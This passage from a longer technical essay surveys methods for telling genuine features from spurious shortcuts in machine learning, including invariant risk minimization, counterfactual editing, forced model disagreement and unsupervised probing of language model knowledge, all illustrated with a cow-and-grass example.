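Suppose we have animal photographs from two countries, and cows appear in half of each collection. A picture with grass shows a cow 80 percent of the time in the first country and 90 percent in the second, while a cow-shaped animal is a cow in both. If we shuffle the collections together, we lose the evidence that the link between grass and cows differs between countries. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, similarly shuffled together digits from different writers.

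Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned such comparisons into a statistical procedure. For every set $S$ of measured variables, they test whether one equation predicts the target $Y$ in every environment $e$:

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e_S\,\gamma + \varepsilon^e.$$

The coefficients $\gamma$ and the distribution of the errors $\varepsilon^e$ must be the same in every environment, and the errors must be independent of the variables in $S$. The procedure keeps only the variables that belong to every set that passes.

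Suppose the direct causes of $Y$ satisfy these conditions, and each test rejects a true hypothesis at most 5 percent of the time. The procedure then has at least a 95 percent chance of listing only direct causes, because the set of direct causes passes with at least that probability, and when it does, no other variable can belong to every passing set. If all the data come from one environment, the empty set also passes, so the procedure lists no causes, however many examples we have.

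The number of sets doubles with each new variable, so 20 variables already give more than a million. Photographs raise a further problem, because their measured variables are pixels, and no single pixel makes something a cow. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, therefore learns the features as well:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

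Here $\Phi$ turns a photograph into features, $w$ turns the features into a prediction, and $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. The constraint requires the same $w$ to be the best in every environment. If $\Phi$ encoded only the ground, then for a photograph with grass the best $w$ would predict a cow at odds of 4 to 1 in the first country and 9 to 1 in the second. No single $w$ is best in both, so $\Phi$ has to leave out the ground.

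This problem is very hard to solve directly, so the practical version replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

Now $\Phi$ makes the prediction and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1. The penalty is zero when making all the predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the error in any environment. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

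Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on coloured digits. The network had to tell low digits from high ones, but the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, so no rule based on the digit alone could be right more than 75 percent of the time. The colour matched the label in 80 percent of the pictures in one training environment, 90 percent in the other, and 10 percent in the test set.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy when colour misleads |
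|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

### When invariance methods fail

The practical version of invariant risk minimization can do worse than ordinary training even with unlimited data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduced the coloured digits to two signals, digit and colour. In one case, the digit matched the label 90 percent of the time in both training and test. The colour matched it 80 percent of the time in one training environment, 75 percent in the other, and 10 percent in the test. The table gives the average error, measured as half the squared difference between prediction and label.

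| Environment | Ordinary training | Full IRM | Version that checks only a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Second training environment | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test, with colour reversed | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

All three rules gave yes-or-no answers that followed the digit, but colour affected the last rule's confidence the most. Checking a multiplier is a weaker test than checking the full constraint, and some mixtures of digit and colour pass the multiplier check.

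The number of environments matters too. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) covers data in which some features keep their relation to the label and others change with the environment. In the linear case, IRM finds the right rule if there are more environments than dimensions of changing features, and otherwise relies on the changing features. Grass, weather, season, camera and distance are at least five such dimensions, so two countries would not be enough. In the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that some predictors almost satisfy the IRM objective and look right on the training environments, yet have almost no accuracy when the correlations reverse.

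Even when the data determine an invariant rule, we may be unable to find it. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe problems that an exhaustive search could solve with a reasonable number of examples but no fast algorithm could, assuming that a related problem is hard.

The opposite mistake is to discard too much. A rule that ignores the photograph can be perfectly invariant, just as a constant is trivially a redund. *DivIL* (2025) describes a milder form, "over-invariance", in which a method discards minor but genuine features along with the spurious ones.

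*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites an influential comparison in which carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the leading methods for coping with new environments. David Lopez-Paz, who helped invent invariant risk minimization (IRM), writes that the evidence for its superiority was limited.

IRM looks better when researchers build the environments around a known shortcut. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) created shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, then reversed them in the test data. IRM beat ordinary training on the reversed data in all nine set-ups, by 7 to 58 percentage points, but did 2 to 12 points worse on data like the training data. In principle, it had no advantage when the shortcut was equally strong in both environments, because its penalty relies on that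 strength differing.

They also used biographies in which gender predicted profession 99 percent of the time in one training environment and 80 percent in the other. When this relationship was reversed, accuracy averaged over ten pairs of professions was 43 percent for ordinary training and 79 percent for IRM. But they needed gender labels to build the environments, so they already knew which shortcut to look for. They also trained only a single layer on top of a fixed language model, and a network that can change all its weights has more ways to satisfy IRM's penalty while still using the shortcut.

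A shared artifact passes the test if it is equally predictive in every environment. If the ground matched the animal in 90 percent of the pictures from both countries, grass would indicate a cow 90 percent of the time in both, and IRM would have no basis for rejecting it. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) calls such cues "spurious invariant features" and tries to filter them out. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows that the practical penalty can accept a spurious feature even when the environments are very similar but not identical. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the environments have to vary the right factor, so adding countries would not help if cows stood on grass equally often in all of them. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*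 (2021) adds that we can't verify invariance across all possible environments without making assumptions, since we never see them all.

Lopez-Paz's *Against All Likelihood* (2026) treats the difference between a meaningful abstraction and a shared shortcut as a question about objectivity. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that a fact is objective if it stays the same under all admissible transformations. In relativity, for example, the interval between two events is the same for all uniformly moving observers. Nozick didn't think we could know in advance which transformations are admissible. Scientists work that out gradually, revising their list of transformations and their list of facts together. We know that a cow on a beach is still a cow, so we know to vary the background, but nobody has comparable knowledge about every trace that a scanner leaves in an image.

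### Latents that survive a change of mixture

Invariance methods compare how features relate to a label. Wentworth and Lorell have a theorem about natural latents that works without labels. It concerns a mixture of several distributions over the same parts,

$$P(X) = \sum_k \alpha_k P_k(X),$$

where $P_k$ might describe the photographs from country $k$ and the weight $\alpha_k$ is that country's share of the collection. A single rule, $P(\Lambda \mid X)$, must define the latent variable in all the countries. If $\Lambda$ is a natural latent whatever the weights are, it is a natural latent in every country separately. The proof takes one step, since we can set one country's weight to 1 and the others to 0.

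For redundancy, we don't need to change the weights. If seeing one part of a photograph leaves at most $\varepsilon$ bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda$ in the mixture, it leaves at most $\varepsilon/\alpha_k$ bits in country $k$, where $\alpha_k$ is that country's share of the pictures. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the limit is 0.2 bits for a country that supplies half the pictures and 10 bits for one that supplies 1 percent. A 10-bit limit is useless for a yes-or-no feature, which never has more than 1 bit of uncertainty.

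The mediator condition has to be tested at every weighting of the collections, because opposite correlations can cancel when the collections are pooled. Suppose cows always stand on grass and camels on sand in one collection, and the reverse is true in the other. If we pool them equally, a patch showing the ground and a patch showing the animal look independent, and a constant counts as a natural latent because there is no dependence to explain. At proportions of 60 and 40 percent, the patches share 0.03 bits, and in each collection alone they share a full bit, so testing other weightings rules out the constant.

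Wentworth and Lorell also propose a version that requires only that very small changes in the weights leave the error unchanged. That requirement seems too weak, because this example meets it. The shared information is at its minimum when the weights are equal, so a tiny change in the weights barely affects it.

Peters and colleagues take a closely parallel approach, treating each environment as a mixture of underlying settings with its own weights. Beyond plain redundancy, the theorem shows that the latent works in each source of data, not only in the pool. But if every country uses the two tinted cameras from the blank-wall example, the tint is a natural latent for any choice of weights, even though it is an artifact. Grass also stays readable from most patches in every country. The theorem doesn't involve labels, so we can't use it to check whether we were right to call the grass detector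 "cow".

### Editing the cue

Researchers can also vary the animal and the background separately. They put the cow on a beach and check that the answer stays the same, then put a camel in the pasture and check that the answer changes. A grass detector fails both checks. The background swaps and overlap sentences described earlier are tests of this kind.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2020), crowd workers edited film reviews to reverse their verdicts without making unnecessary changes. A classifier that had learned to recognize the verdict should have reversed its answer too. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the edited reviews did poorly on the other set. Those trained on both did well on both, and they relied less on words that indicated only the film's genre.

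The edits made a useful test, but later work found mixed results from training on them. Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why. The words that workers change are usually good clues, but a network trained on the edits may neglect other good clues that the workers left alone. For example, if everyone who turns a cow into a camel edits only the hump, a network can learn humps and ignore legs and heads. The edits can also strengthen existing spurious correlations.

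Editing inputs can reveal a shortcut that average accuracy hides, as in a recent study by Grunenwald and colleagues. They used film reviews in which Morgan Freeman's name tended to appear with praise and Adam Sandler's with criticism. They then tested each review with no added name, with the name that matched its verdict, and with the name that didn't.

| Version of the review | Ordinary training | IRM with a strong penalty |
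|---|---|---|
| No name added | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name fits the verdict | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the verdict | 57.4% | 67.1% |

Ordinary training was more accurate across all the versions combined, at 73.9 percent against 70.4, but only the separate rows show that it depended much more on the names. Even these rows can understate that dependence, because the effects on positive and negative reviews may partly cancel.

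Redundancy makes editing harder. If an editor paints sand over most of a pasture but leaves some grass between the cow's legs, a network may still detect the grass, and we would underestimate how much it relies on the ground. Editing can also add a cue, since the sharp edges of a cut-and-pasted cow may become one. And we can only edit cues we have thought of, which makes it much harder to replace every effect a scanner has on an X-ray than to replace a field.

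### Changing how networks train

A feature that is useful only under one way of training may reflect the method more than the world. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues applied this test to the imperceptible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues had found to predict labels. They tried to learn from these patterns with methods that don't use labels, including contrastive learning, filling in hidden parts of a picture, and generating pictures from noise. The patterns were far less useful for these methods than for classification, while ordinary and robust features transferred well. Li and colleagues concluded that the patterns behave like shortcuts for a particular kind of training.

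This is good evidence against the idea that the patterns are general-purpose features that people fail to see. It doesn't show that the patterns are absent from the photographs, since the classifiers learned from them.

Grass would probably pass the same test, because it helps a classifier name cows, a contrastive network match two crops of a picture, and another network fill in a missing patch of pasture. A genuine feature, such as a plumage colour that distinguishes two species, could fail because the random colour changes in contrastive training also train a network to ignore it. The test is therefore better at exposing cues that only one objective rewards than at exposing backgrounds.

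Another warning sign is how early a network learns a feature. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) classified each picture at every layer by its nearest neighbours, and recorded the first layer after which the answer no longer changed. A cluster of pictures whose answers settle in the first few layers suggests that the network is using an easy cue. In their experiments, such clusters appeared within two passes through the training data.

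They also used stacked pictures like those in the simplicity-bias experiment, with the bottom one as the core feature. When the bottom half showed a coat or a dress and the top half a digit, accuracy on the bottom half alone was 51 percent, about the same as guessing. When they replaced the digit with an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to recognise than clothing, accuracy on the clothing alone was 99 percent. So a spurious feature may do little harm if it is harder to learn than the core one. But the core feature can be easy too, and a network might also recognise a cow against a plain white wall in its first few layers. An early answer is therefore a reason to inspect the pictures, but it doesn't prove that the network used a spurious feature.

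When researchers have versions of the data with and without a cue, they can compare networks that differ only in their exposure to it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained some blocks of layers on pictures without the shortcut and others on pictures with it. No single block accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and later ones mostly by losing the core feature. We should therefore not expect to find the shortcut in a single layer that we can inspect or delete.

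### Collecting the data again

The calculation about shared evidence showed that one network trained on separately collected photographs can provide better evidence that an abstraction is meaningful than any number of networks trained on the old ones, because its features may differ from theirs. If the new photographs show cows in barns, on roads and on beaches, a grass detector no longer helps to identify the cows.

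Lopez-Paz gives the example of a false sentence, "Berlin is the capital of France." If a language model's training text repeats it often enough, the model will assign it a high probability. We would believe it only if newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers independently agreed that it was true.

New data should come from a source that doesn't share whatever might have created the artifact. New photographers with the same instructions may frame cows in the same way, and new hospitals may use the same make of scanner. In the terms of *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, new data expose sampling-induced shortcuts more reliably than world-induced ones. A photographer's signature should disappear from a new collection, but most cows will still be on grass unless someone looks for cows that aren't.

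We also have to compare which features the networks use, not only which ones they represent. If we accepted any feature that a probe can find in both networks, we would count the hospital signature in tissue slides as a meaningful abstraction. It is safer to show both networks pictures in which the two candidate features conflict, such as cows on sand and empty pastures, and see which feature their answers follow.

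### Forcing models to disagree

Separately trained networks tend to rely on the same easy feature, but researchers can train a group of them to rely on different ones. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) did this in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* by penalising pairs of models whose answers were sensitive to the same parts of the input. One of their tests used collages of four small pictures, any of which was enough to predict the label. Ordinary networks relied on the simplest picture, a handwritten digit, while the group trained with the penalty included models that used the others.

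Models can easily avoid this penalty when a spurious feature is encoded redundantly. If grass fills the photograph, one model can detect it on the left and another on the right, so they are sensitive to different pixels but use the same shortcut.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) avoid this problem in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, because their method, DivDis, compares the models' answers instead. It trains several classifiers on one shared network, and requires all of them to fit the labelled pictures. On a second set of pictures, which needs no labels, it penalises the mutual information between their answers:

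$$\sum_i \text{error}(f_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} I\big(f_i(x);\, f_j(x)\big).$$

Another term stops a classifier from assigning the same label to nearly every unlabelled picture. If the second set shows cows and camels equally often on each kind of ground, the outputs of two grass detectors share one bit of information, while those of a grass detector and an animal detector share none. The penalty is therefore lower for one detector of each kind than for two grass detectors.

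A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the classifiers disagree. A single correct label for a cow on a beach is enough to choose between the two. If labels are wrong 5 percent of the time, the majority of three such labels will indicate the right classifier with 99 percent probability. If we instead chose pictures at random, and the ground matched the animal in 95 percent of them, we would have to label 20 on average to find one on which the classifiers disagree.

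An advantage of this method over editing is that nobody has to name the shortcut beforehand. But the second set has to contain pictures that show one cue without the other. If every cow in it stands on grass, the two detectors give identical answers and the penalty can't separate them. The group may also split over something irrelevant, such as fences and clouds, and never produce a cow detector. The labels can only select the best rule the group has learned, and they supply the human concept that the training pictures didn't specify.

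### What unlabelled structure cannot settle

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that an algorithm cannot, in general, find the environments by itself without further assumptions or information.

For example, suppose the ground and a blurry view of the animal each match the label 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. The data could be an equal mixture from two countries, where the ground matches the label 80 percent of the time in one and 100 percent in the other, while the animal matches it 90 percent of the time in both. The animal would then be the stable feature. But the pooled photographs would have exactly the same statistics if the ground matched 90 percent of the time in both countries and the animal matched 80 percent in one and 100 percent in the other. The ground would then be the stable feature, so no amount of pooled data can distinguish the two cases.

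A record of where or when each photograph was taken may resolve this. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes how ZIN uses such information to infer environments and learn invariant features together. Peters and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds if we split the data by something the target doesn't influence, such as a photograph's date, which the animal's species doesn't affect. Grouping by caption could distort the relation we want to test, because people write captions after seeing the animal.

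The same difficulty affects attempts to find out what a language model knows. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth through consistency. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". If a probe gives the two statements probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, it should minimise

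$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes assigning 0.5 to both. The method doesn't use correct answers, so it is attractive for questions that people can't answer.

In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that properties other than truth also have this structure. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana, a probe gets a perfect score if it gives the "yes" statement a probability of 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent, and does the reverse for the "no" statement. In one experiment, the researchers added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, and the method often identified the added word instead of the answer. In another, it identified the opinion of a character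 in the text. They concluded that such methods find whichever feature is most prominent.

A grass detector would also pass a consistency test, because it would label every pasture picture as a cow and not a camel, and every desert picture as a camel and not a cow.

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) improves these searches by first grouping similar internal activity and removing the differences between groups. This makes distracting features less prominent, but the method still doesn't distinguish what a model knows from what it attributes to someone else.

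*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches for labels that a model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. On several tasks, training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones. But the method failed for a preference that was not already prominent in the model, such as an arbitrary taste for poems about the sun. It is therefore useful for recovering concepts that are already prominent in a model, but it doesn't reliably show whether those are the concepts we mean.

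Repeated sampling from one model has a similar weakness. Chang and Geng (2026) argue in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* that a majority vote over a model's answers fails on questions about cause and effect, because many wrong lines of reasoning lead to the same mistake of treating correlation as causation. In a test on questions GPT-4 Turbo had answered wrongly, voting corrected fewer mistakes than telling the model its answer was wrong.

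### What each test needs and misses

The tests are most useful together. Forced disagreement can suggest a cue that nobody had considered, editing can show whether a network relies on it, and a separate collection can show whether the cue is still linked to the label elsewhere. The table assumes that the training photographs mostly show cows on grass.

| Test | What it needs | Would it expose the grass detector? | Shortcuts it misses |
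|---|---|---|---|
| Compare environments | Settings in which the cue's link to the label varies | Yes, if cows stand on grass more often in some places than in others | Cues that predict the label equally well everywhere |
| Change the mixture | Several collections and one rule that defines the latent in all of them | No, because grass is readable in every collection | Artifacts that all the collections contain |
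| Edit the cue | A known cue and a clean way to change it | Yes | Cues that nobody has thought of or can edit |
| Change the training objective | Other ways to learn from the same pictures | Probably not | Cues that help with many objectives |
| Look for early learning | Access to the network's layers, preferably during training | It would raise suspicion | Cues that are no easier than the core feature |
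| Collect new data | Different places, people and equipment | Yes, if the new cows are often off the grass | Habits and correlations common to both collections |
| Force disagreement | Unlabelled pictures in which the cues conflict, and a few labels | Yes, if one of the models learns the animal | Cues that never come apart in those pictures |
| Search for consistency | Pairs of opposite statements | No | Any prominent feature that gives consistent answers |
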